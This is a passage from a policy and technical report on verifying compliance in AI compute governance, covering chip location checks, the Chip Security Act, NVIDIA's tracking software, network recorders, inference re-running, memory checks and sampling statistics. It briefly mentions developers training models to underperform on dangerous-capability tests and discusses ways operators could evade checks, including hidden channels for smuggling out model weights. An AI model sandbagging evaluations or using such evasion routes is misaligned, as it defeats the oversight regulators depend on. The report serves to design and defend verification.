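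Governments that hold the power to stop chips could also abuse it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and urge particular caution with tools that also enforce rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve every enforcement action. This protects against one government acting alone, but several could still abuse the power together.

Reporting is therefore the better place to start, because owners don't have to accept an off-switch, errors are easier to correct, and the hardware only needs to be tamper-evident. Refusal makes more sense for the few violations where even a prompt report would come too late.

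### Rules that a program can test

Both kinds of chip need a rule precise enough for a program to apply. A limit on training operations is almost that precise, because a program can add up the operations and check whether the total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>.

Even this rule needs careful definition. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 accelerators perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 25 days. If the operator stops there and later trains the same model for ten more days, the second run adds about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each run is below the European threshold, but together they come to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so the program has to link the two runs. It can do so if each certificate contains hashes of the model's weights before and after training, because the second run starts with the weights that the first one produced.

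The rule also has to specify whether to count failed runs and calculations that accelerators repeat to save memory. It needs a method for counting low-precision arithmetic too, since an operation on 8-bit numbers takes fewer computing resources than one on 16-bit numbers. Two programs written in good faith could return opposite verdicts on the same training run if they treat these cases differently.

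Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to automate checks on training. Developers could use a programming interface that blocks forbidden work. A program could scan their code and usage data for signs of it. Or developers could give a specific reason why a run complies, such as that it only slightly adjusts an approved model, and the program would check only that claim.

A program cannot check compliance with a demand for "adequate safeguards", because adequacy depends on what the model can do, who uses it and how much risk people will accept. Voluntary pledges are often as vague. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six AI companies signed a document in September 2026 promising, among other things, to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, which no program can test as written.

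A regulator could replace "adequate safeguards" with conditions like these:

- The model refuses at least 99% of the 5,000 questions in an approved set, as judged by an approved marking program.
- Every server applies an approved filter to the model's answers.
- The latest test is no more than 90 days old.
- An accredited auditor has signed a statement that the safeguards are adequate for the model with this hash.

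A program can check all four. For the fourth, a person makes the judgement, and the program confirms only that an authorised person made it about this exact model. This is useful where no test captures what the law is meant to achieve.

A developer can meet a precise condition without serving its purpose. In an example from *Beyond Training*, an ability might need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one model but only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that does more computation for each answer. The second model would comply with a training limit despite having the same ability. Safety tests have a similar weakness. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluators can learn much from the results about settings they didn't test. Developers could also train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled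 Guarantees for AI Compute* calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a separate question from whether an operator obeys it. A certificate can prove that a particular model scored 96% on a particular test, but not that a model with this score is safe. Regulators will need to replace tests as they learn which ones developers can game, so a law should set the aim and let the regulator keep a list of approved tests and pass marks that it can revise.

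## What has chip location checking shown in practice?

Lawmakers have come closer to demanding proof of location than of any other claim an operator makes about its accelerators. By early December 2026, leaders of the US Congress had agreed to put a chip-tracking bill into the annual defence act, and NVIDIA had just told some foreign customers to run software that reports where its chips are. A location check needs an ordinary attestation and an accurate clock, which is much less than a workload certificate needs.

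Attestation alone can't show that an accelerator has moved, because the operator can forward the verifier's challenges to the new site. But forwarding adds a delay, which the verifier can measure.

### Timing a signed answer

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an accelerator. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that an attacker can fake them. The main alternative uses landmark servers, whose own positions the verifier already knows:

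1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the key on file for that chip.
4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, then:

maximum distance = *v* × *t* / 2

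Suppose a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre, so the signal can cover at most 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

The result can depend on whether the verifier assumes the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum. If the 10,000 accelerators are supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, the verifier may want to rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away. An answer in 10 milliseconds rules it out at either speed. An answer in 15 milliseconds rules it out only at the fibre speed, because the limit is 1,500 km in fibre but 2,250 km in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, because an operator could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is nearly as fast as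 light in a vacuum.

Real networks make the limit looser because cables take indirect routes, switches add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. For a chip 100 km from the landmark, light in fibre needs only one millisecond for the round trip. If everything else adds nine, the verifier again measures 10 milliseconds and can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 km. The verifier can repeat the challenge and use the fastest answer, since congestion can only add delay. Placing landmarks close to large data centres also helps.

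Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. On a flat map, two landmarks 1,500 km apart that each give a limit of 1,000 km leave an overlap of about one-seventh of either circle. An operator can deliberately delay the chip's responses, but this only enlarges the overlap. If the verifier treated each response time as an estimate of the real distance instead of an upper limit, selective delays could shift the chip's apparent position.

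All of these checks locate the key rather than the chip itself. If an operator extracts the key, as researchers have done with host processors, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can respond in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. The GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel measured may not work as a second check, because their test takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1% in that time would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of thousands of kilometres.

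### From a demonstration to a condition of sale

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers had demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 by September 2025, using Google cloud servers as landmarks. The demonstration suggests that the keys already in these chips are sufficient and that the method doesn't need a new chip design. Because the participants were willing, it doesn't show how well the method works against an operator that is trying to cheat.

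The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers delay-based checks the most promising approach. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, so the $1 million estimate seems to leave out new landmarks. Using existing cloud servers could narrow the gap between the estimates. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the servers in one alleged smuggling case. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

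In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described NVIDIA's own location software, which was optional and not yet released. Customers would install it themselves. It would estimate a chip's location using the GPU's confidential computing functions and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. Blackwell GPUs would get it first, and NVIDIA was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

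The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs. Customers therefore had a reason to install it unrelated to export controls.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made location-checking software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips these companies have and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. But it hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, as TechRadar's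 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out.

NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other companies' chips. The number of GPUs covered doesn't show how accurately the software locates them or whether it has ever detected a diverted one.

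### When a chip doesn't answer

A quick, correctly signed response is good evidence that a chip is where it should be. A missing response is much harder to interpret, because a remote check can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a broken one if neither responds.

| Why the chip is silent | What could confirm the explanation |
|---|---|
| It is in storage | An inspector opens the box and checks the serial number |
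| It is broken | The repair record and the failed part |
| The operator keeps the site offline for security | An audit on site |
| The network has failed | The chip answers again once the fault is fixed |
| Someone has diverted it | The operator can't produce it |

At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, treating every unresponsive chip as smuggled would produce 500 false accusations a year among the 10,000 accelerators. A more practical rule would require the operator to report storage and repairs in advance. An inspector would visit if any chip was unresponsive for 30 days without an explanation, or if many stopped responding at once. The inspector would need to be able to look inside the boxes for any rule of this kind to work.

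Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* recounts testimony by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company visited a data centre in Malaysia as part of its checks on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. NVIDIA suspended shipments to Megaspeed after learning that it couldn't open certain boxes at one site. Remote checks would have received no response, because chips in a sealed box can't respond to a challenge. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed. The company says it complies with export law, and Huang told senators that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

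Many smuggled chips would never respond to a location check. Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit, often through a shell company in a third country that relabels them and then disappears. Such a chip never reaches a customer who would install NVIDIA's software. The verifier can detect that it is missing only by comparing the responses with a list of every exported chip, and IAPS recommends combining delay-based checks with a central registry for similar reasons. An export licence could then require each chip's first response by a deadline, such as 60 days after shipment. This check would still miss unregistered chips.

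### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later, with sponsors from both parties. The Senate bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, covered chips are the high-performance chips in export control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

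Later drafts gave companies more time and more ways to comply. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year. Another draft on the committee's website lists three possible security mechanisms: regular on-site audits or inventories, regular certifications by a company headquartered in the US, and timed answers to a landmark server. For the second option, the certifying company must show that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips.

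The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025). A later text from the House Rules Committee, dated 28 June 2026, requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. This is a narrower question than where the chip is, so a company could answer it without revealing the location of a particular data centre.

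On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bill to the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed. It was not yet law because both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

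The law's effect will depend largely on which mechanisms the department accepts. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill allows sworn company statements as well as inspections and timed signals. If the department readily accepted statements, it would again be relying on companies' own reports.

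### The arguments over tracking

Supporters argue that existing controls let too many chips through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, and in October 2026 the company still called the known amount insignificant. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he accepted at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA's chips into China. He also told the senators that NVIDIA has little visibility after a computer maker sells a system containing its chips. This is a good argument for checking the chips themselves, because a seller can vet its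 own customers much more easily than its customers' customers.

Critics first questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators can disable location signals or route them through other computers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, calls geolocation brittle and untested at scale.

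Routing a challenge through another computer doesn't defeat a timed location check, because the signal still has to travel to the distant chip and back. Someone can still evade the check by stopping the chip from responding, unless somebody investigates missing responses. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware, but argues that faking the location of many thousands of chips would be difficult. This argument is strongest for large data centres and weak for a smuggler with a few GPUs.

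NVIDIA's conduct has also weakened the objection that location checking isn't feasible. Bill Foster, one of the House bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him they could comply, though never in writing. NVIDIA didn't confirm this, but it has since required the neoclouds to use location software, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the idea is unworkable. It is still unclear whether the software is reliable enough to support a prosecution or the rejection of an export licence.

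The security objection starts from the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s and which would have let the authorities read encrypted phone calls. Only one commercial phone ever used it. Hoefer warns that location features could likewise create targets for attackers and expose sensitive sites. The comparison with Clipper is weak for delay-based checks, because a chip can sign a nonce without giving anyone access to its data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also quotes a clause under which the law can't be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Hoefer's worry about sensitive sites is harder to dismiss, because several landmarks close to a data centre could locate it fairly precisely, and a central registry of such results would be valuable to a spy.

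Companies also object to the burden. Hoefer expects honest companies to pay for tracking and deal with false alarms while smugglers evade the system. He would prefer better customer vetting, oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. In *Tracking AI Chips*, which Tavenner introduces, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examine the cost and value of the methods. According to Infobae, CSET found timed signals the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. A company that already runs confidential computing on connected servers should therefore face a modest burden. An offline site would need audits instead, which cost more but avoid connecting a secure facility to the internet.

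Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary working for a Chinese one, and its responses to a landmark would be the same in both cases. Chinese companies can also rent computing in other countries without importing chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Location checks are useful against smuggling, but making them more effective will also make renting more attractive.

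### NVIDIA's servers and foreign buyers

The technology changed little between the H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's announcement in November 2026, but political pressure on the company grew a great deal. NVIDIA made the announcement after reports about Megaspeed and about Jensen Huang's relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives, and three days before Huang's public hearing. A working method and a low price had not been enough to persuade the company. Advocates of other kinds of hardware verification should probably expect manufacturers to need similar pressure, and should have a tested product ready for when a manufacturer suddenly needs one.

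Because NVIDIA moved quickly, it controls most of the process. According to TRT World, it runs the servers that measure the delay. It also makes the chips, certifies their keys and decides which customers have to take part. NVIDIA could lose a customer and face an investigation each time it finds a diverted chip, so the Commerce Department shouldn't rely on the company's summary of the results. The department could run some landmarks itself. Anyone with the chips' public keys and a landmark in a known place could check the signatures and times independently, if the chips accept their challenges.

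Foreign buyers have a different reason to want independent landmarks. If a buyer's own government ran one, it could challenge a false claim that the buyer's chips had moved. The H20 dispute showed that talk in Washington of tracking chips can make American chips look suspicious even if nobody finds a back door. Transformer describes the fear that tracking will drive governments towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although their chips were still well behind American ones.

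Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together without revealing exactly where they are. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to move the whole group, which some do. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments can include 10,000 GPUs that go straight into a data centre. If all of them moved together, they could still pass the check at the new site.

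Independent landmarks don't address a buyer's concerns about future laws. The current bill would show where chips are without disabling them, but Foster plans to propose a stricter one in 2027. Under that proposal, Infobae reports, each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could connect, so chips could be disabled as well as located. A buyer in Malaysia deciding whether to install 10,000 American accelerators has to consider that the keys that now prove their location might later be used to check a licence that Washington could withhold.

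## Can compliance be checked without trusting the accelerators?

Attestation reports, workload certificates and timed location checks all depend on keys inside the operator's machines. If the two sides can't agree to trust those machines, they can surround the accelerators with simpler devices that record what goes in and out. Tampering with an accelerator then matters much less, because nobody relies on its reports.

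Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed part of this in 2023, but with the recording done on the chip. Each chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights it is training. The developer keeps a training transcript with the data, settings and intermediate weights needed to repeat the run. Inspectors take the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show that each snapshot came from a declared run. The inspectors can repeat parts of that run, and the developer commits to its account before it knows which parts they will check. But the scheme relies on the chip's firmware to log the snapshots, and altered firmware could skip some.

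Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) proposes moving the recording outside the chip. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and invites experts to find mistakes in the overview, which is a working draft.

### From network traffic to a repeated answer

Suppose the operator divides its 10,000 accelerators into 25 groups of 400, and each group can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables. A customer's question would pass through the system like this:

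1. The question enters a group through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network recorder captures both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The recorder hashes the traffic in blocks and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
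3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest that says what each series of hashes contains, such as one answer from a particular model.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching data into an auditing facility in its own building, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. The facility's computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation and compare the result with the recorded answer. They can also check whether the model is on an approved list and whether its use was permitted.
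7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a short result to both sides.

The verifier never sees the question, the answer or the model. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

The auditing facility would contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set can use fast accelerators that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the declared answer, so a compromised accelerator can't fake a match. Both sides only have to inspect simple parts such as the glass splitters, which are much easier to examine than the chips discussed earlier.

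### How much has to be re-run?

The verifier can sample very sparsely. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, whether there are a million records or a trillion. If the falsified records also account for 0.1% of the computing, the hidden work on the 10,000 accelerators would take about 80 years to reach the European training threshold. But an operator could concentrate its hidden work in a few very large records, so the verifier should sample records in proportion to the computing each represents.

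*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computation needed to check a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Re-running 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. One accelerator at the speed assumed earlier could do this in under three hours. Three ordinary server processors could do it in a day, but it would take about 30 to also imitate a GPU's exact arithmetic. Much longer exchanges and ten times as many checks could raise the number of processors to several thousand.

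Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing facility. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a certain computation, without revealing the secret data. The system overview cites zkLLM, a method that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 proofs a day would occupy about 30 A100s. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding, which can make even an honest re-run give a different answer.

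### Small differences between honest runs

Accelerators round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the accelerator processes together). A tiny difference can change one token, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

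Their own method tolerates such differences. The operator and verifier use the same random seed, so chance affects both runs in the same way. The verifier feeds the complete answer through its own copy of the model and scores how far each token is from the one that copy would have chosen. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer, and the operator does no extra work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the operator secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting a subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the operator also saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values,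 two tokens are enough to detect the four-bit compression.

Detection was harder with mixed hardware. For the largest model, when honest runs could come from either A100s or H200s, the standard token score no longer reliably detected a slight increase in the randomness of word choice. Detecting the compressed working memory from fingerprints took about 7.3 bytes per token when an A100 produced the answer and an H200 checked it, compared with 0.3 when an H200 did both. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 3,200 checks on an honest operator would produce about 32 false alarms.

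Cankaya tries to remove the differences instead of tolerating them. He found that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results if the GPU type, software, model and batch size stayed the same. Some compressed models were exceptions because their software adds numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish. This is consistent with the 80 answers, since a busy server's batch size varies from moment to moment.

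The operator therefore has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the batch size. Usually only the batch size changes during operation, so the operator adds one number to the record for each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It matched every intermediate value in one type of block in Qwen3-4B on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million values.

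This is strong evidence that exact re-running is possible, but the program handles a small model with a simpler design than most frontier models. It also covers only running a finished model, not training one. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although predictable alternatives exist. In the comments on the system overview, a critic argued that one unpredictable component could break exact re-running and that any software update might introduce one. After Cankaya pointed to his tests, the critic accepted the case for finished models but not for training.

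### Hidden messages

Exact re-running also makes it harder to hide data in answers. An operator could secretly train a forbidden model in the data centre and smuggle out its weights through the choice of words in replies to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a check that tolerates small differences allows about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, compared with up to 17 without any check. At 0.1 bits per token, if each of the 10,000 accelerators produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out 2 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. This assumes that the accelerators are always fully busy and that the operator controls every answer.

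A sender can also hide messages in network traffic by using packet header fields that it can fill fairly freely, or by varying the gaps between packets. The proposed recorder overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, so neither side can choose them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

An untrusted accelerator could convey information by choosing when to fake a breakdown. If it can break off an answer after any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point conveys about 13 bits. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, 10,000 accelerators would break down about five times a day, so faking breakdowns at that rate could convey roughly 60 bits a day. That is far too little to steal a model but could be enough for a short result.

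An operator could bypass the recorder by using radio, sound or signals in the power cables. The design in the system overview is meant to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second, because blocking every bit is unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, sending a terabyte would take about 250 years. The defences include filters on power cables, shielded enclosures and jamming equipment. Filters and shielding already protect rooms used for secret work, but nobody makes them cheaply enough and in large enough quantities for large data centres. A technician could also carry data out on a disk, so the recorder still needs the cameras and monitored doors described earlier.

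### Work on spare capacity

The recorder makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but doesn't stop the work itself. Such work needs memory, so a verifier can try to leave none free. The verifier sends random data, which can't be compressed, until that data and the declared work together fill the machine. It then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data at unpredictable times. If the operator has overwritten 10% of the random data to make room for another model, checking 50 pieces has a 99.5% chance of exposing it.

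The answers need a deadline, as in the memory test that Monfared and colleagues ran on an H100, so that the operator can't fetch the data from elsewhere. According to the system overview, a read from a server's own memory takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, and a read from another server over a fast network takes one to two. In principle, a nearby probe could measure the difference, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration over a network. Disconnecting the machine during the test would avoid the problem. Monfared and colleagues issue challenges at random moments because constant ones would use more power and computing time.

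Filling all the memory between jobs would also erase any hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, reports that this takes about 24 hours on NVIDIA's GB200, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, the estimate is 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore use 14% of the available time, or 0.4% if the verifier skipped the disks, but a hidden model could then survive on them.

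Memory checks don't catch an operator that uses the declared model for extra, undeclared requests, because those requests need little additional memory. Rounding could help because it depends on the batch size. If the operator declares 32 requests but processes 40 together, a re-run with 32 may not match the original results. However, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and the software for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is designed to give the same result at every size. A regulator could require software whose results vary with the batch size.

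Power meters can also help, because their readings are difficult to falsify without physically changing the equipment, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a test by Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured the current drawn by a GPU and trained a program to recognise what the GPU was doing. The program distinguished model training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for types of model that weren't in its training data.

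At 97% accuracy, the program would still misclassify about 300 of 10,000 accelerators each time the verifier checks them all. An operator might also disguise training so that it draws power like ordinary use, and the program's accuracy on unfamiliar models doesn't show how well it would detect this. In another approach, the verifier records the power signature of each permitted job, then investigates anything that doesn't match. It isn't yet clear how stable these signatures are or whether each job's signature is distinctive enough.

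A rougher check is to compare total energy use with what the declared jobs should have used. If the estimate had a 5% margin of error, the operator could hide the work of 500 accelerators, enough to reach the European threshold in about 19 months. Power readings can reveal a large undeclared training run, but not which model or data the operator used.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with evidence from people. They propose six layers for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, each of which could verify compliance alone if states fully developed it:

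| Layer | What it adds | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed view of the chips' work | Some are already common, but major security problems remain |
| Network recorders | A check on the data that chips exchange | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | A check that declared work explains all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; also needs trusted computers for re-running work |
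| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of violations | Ready to introduce |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Used in other fields and fairly simple |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | In use for other purposes, but hard for third parties to verify |

They expect that operators will be able to get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers based on people could offer some assurance much sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

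Several layers are better than one because they fail for different reasons. A key stolen from an accelerator doesn't affect the network recorder, and a secret cable that bypasses the recorder doesn't reduce power use. If three independent layers each missed a violation 20% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But the technical layers aren't fully independent. Recorders and power meters both need guards and cameras to protect them, so an operator that corrupted the guards could defeat both.

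The system overview is less cautious. It advises researchers to largely give up on making accelerators that two rival states can trust, and to focus on network recorders and re-running, with memory checks as an option. Cankaya wants equipment that states can install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. This approach is reasonable if an agreement comes soon, because it avoids waiting for new chips, but it depends much more on the recorder and its physical security.

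### What has been built and tested?

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network recorders | In use at stock exchanges and telecoms companies |
| A recorder that both sides can check | Designed and partly simulated, but not built |
| Re-running with tolerance | Tested on three models |
| Exact re-running | Tested in software for finished models, not for training |
| Memory filling | Early experiments on H200s |
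| Recognising training from power use | Tested on GPUs |
| Auditing facility with rival computers | Proposed |
| Shavit's training transcripts combined with logs from chips | Proposed |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration recorder in a few months. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Others have built devices that clean network traffic at this speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem.

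False alarms may be a harder problem. In comments on the system overview, critics argued that if the AI programs that would look for forbidden uses raised many false alarms, a cheating operator could dismiss a real violation as another mistake. Cankaya acknowledges that both sides need an agreed procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was a fault or cheating, but the draft doesn't set one out.

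It also leaves secret data centres to other measures, such as tracking chips. For training, Cankaya suggests auditing finished models until exact re-running is ready. An audit can show what a model does, but not reliably how much computing went into it, so the compute thresholds in existing rules are the hardest to check by audit.

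## What must verification show before regulators or partners rely on it?

Every method described so far can fail, so a regulator or partner has to decide how much proof is enough before it grants a licence, approves an export or signs an agreement. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 accelerators sends a regulator a letter stating that no training run at the site crossed the European threshold last month. The operator also sends 10,000 attestation reports, a page from the manufacturer's verification service showing that all of them passed, and a list of serial numbers. The letter could still be false even if every report is genuine.

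The regulator didn't supply the nonces, so the reports may be old. They cover only the chips that the operator chose to list. They describe firmware, whereas the letter makes a claim about training. The manufacturer did all the checking, and nobody has agreed what happens if 40 chips fail next week. Correcting these faults leads to seven tests:

| The evidence should be | What would pass | What wouldn't |
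|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Signatures from the keys filed with the declaration, made by sealed servers whose processors have no known key-extraction flaw | Signatures from any key that the manufacturer has certified |
| Fresh | Answers to the regulator's own nonce soon after a restart | Saved reports, or a new signature on measurements from 40 days ago |
| Complete for the declared site | An inspector's count that agrees with delivery records and power use | 10,000 valid answers |
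| Relevant to the rule | For a training limit, records of work that account for the available chip-hours | Proof that the firmware is approved |
| Checkable by others | A verifier that the regulator runs, with reference values that an independent laboratory has reproduced | A pass from the operator's software or the manufacturer's service alone |
| Protective of secrets | Hashes mixed with random numbers, totals and yes-or-no results | Copies of the model, or 1,000 power readings a second |
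| Tied to a procedure for failures | Deadlines for retests and inspections, with agreed consequences | A promise to look into problems |

These tests matter in different ways. If the signatures aren't authentic, the rest of the evidence is worthless. Evidence that exposes secrets can still be true, but an operator that expects a check to leak its model will resist the next one. Relevance depends on the rule. A timed location check may be enough for an export licence, but it does almost nothing to prove compliance with a training limit. The regulator should publish its tests before the operator collects any evidence. Otherwise the operator will tend to supply whatever its equipment already produces, which today is mostly proof of identity and firmware.

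Completeness is the easiest test to overlook, because a long list of valid answers looks complete even if some machines are missing from it. It also requires the most human work, since someone has to count the machines.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector who can't examine all 10,000 chips can examine a random sample. Suppose the operator has altered 100 of them. The first chip the inspector picks is unaltered with a probability of 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 are unaltered, and so on. For a sample of *n* chips:

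chance of missing all 100 = (9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × ... × ((9,901 − *n*) / (10,001 − *n*))

The product first falls below 5% at *n* = 294, so 294 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Each altered chip escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − *n*/10,000. If the operator has altered *k* chips, then:

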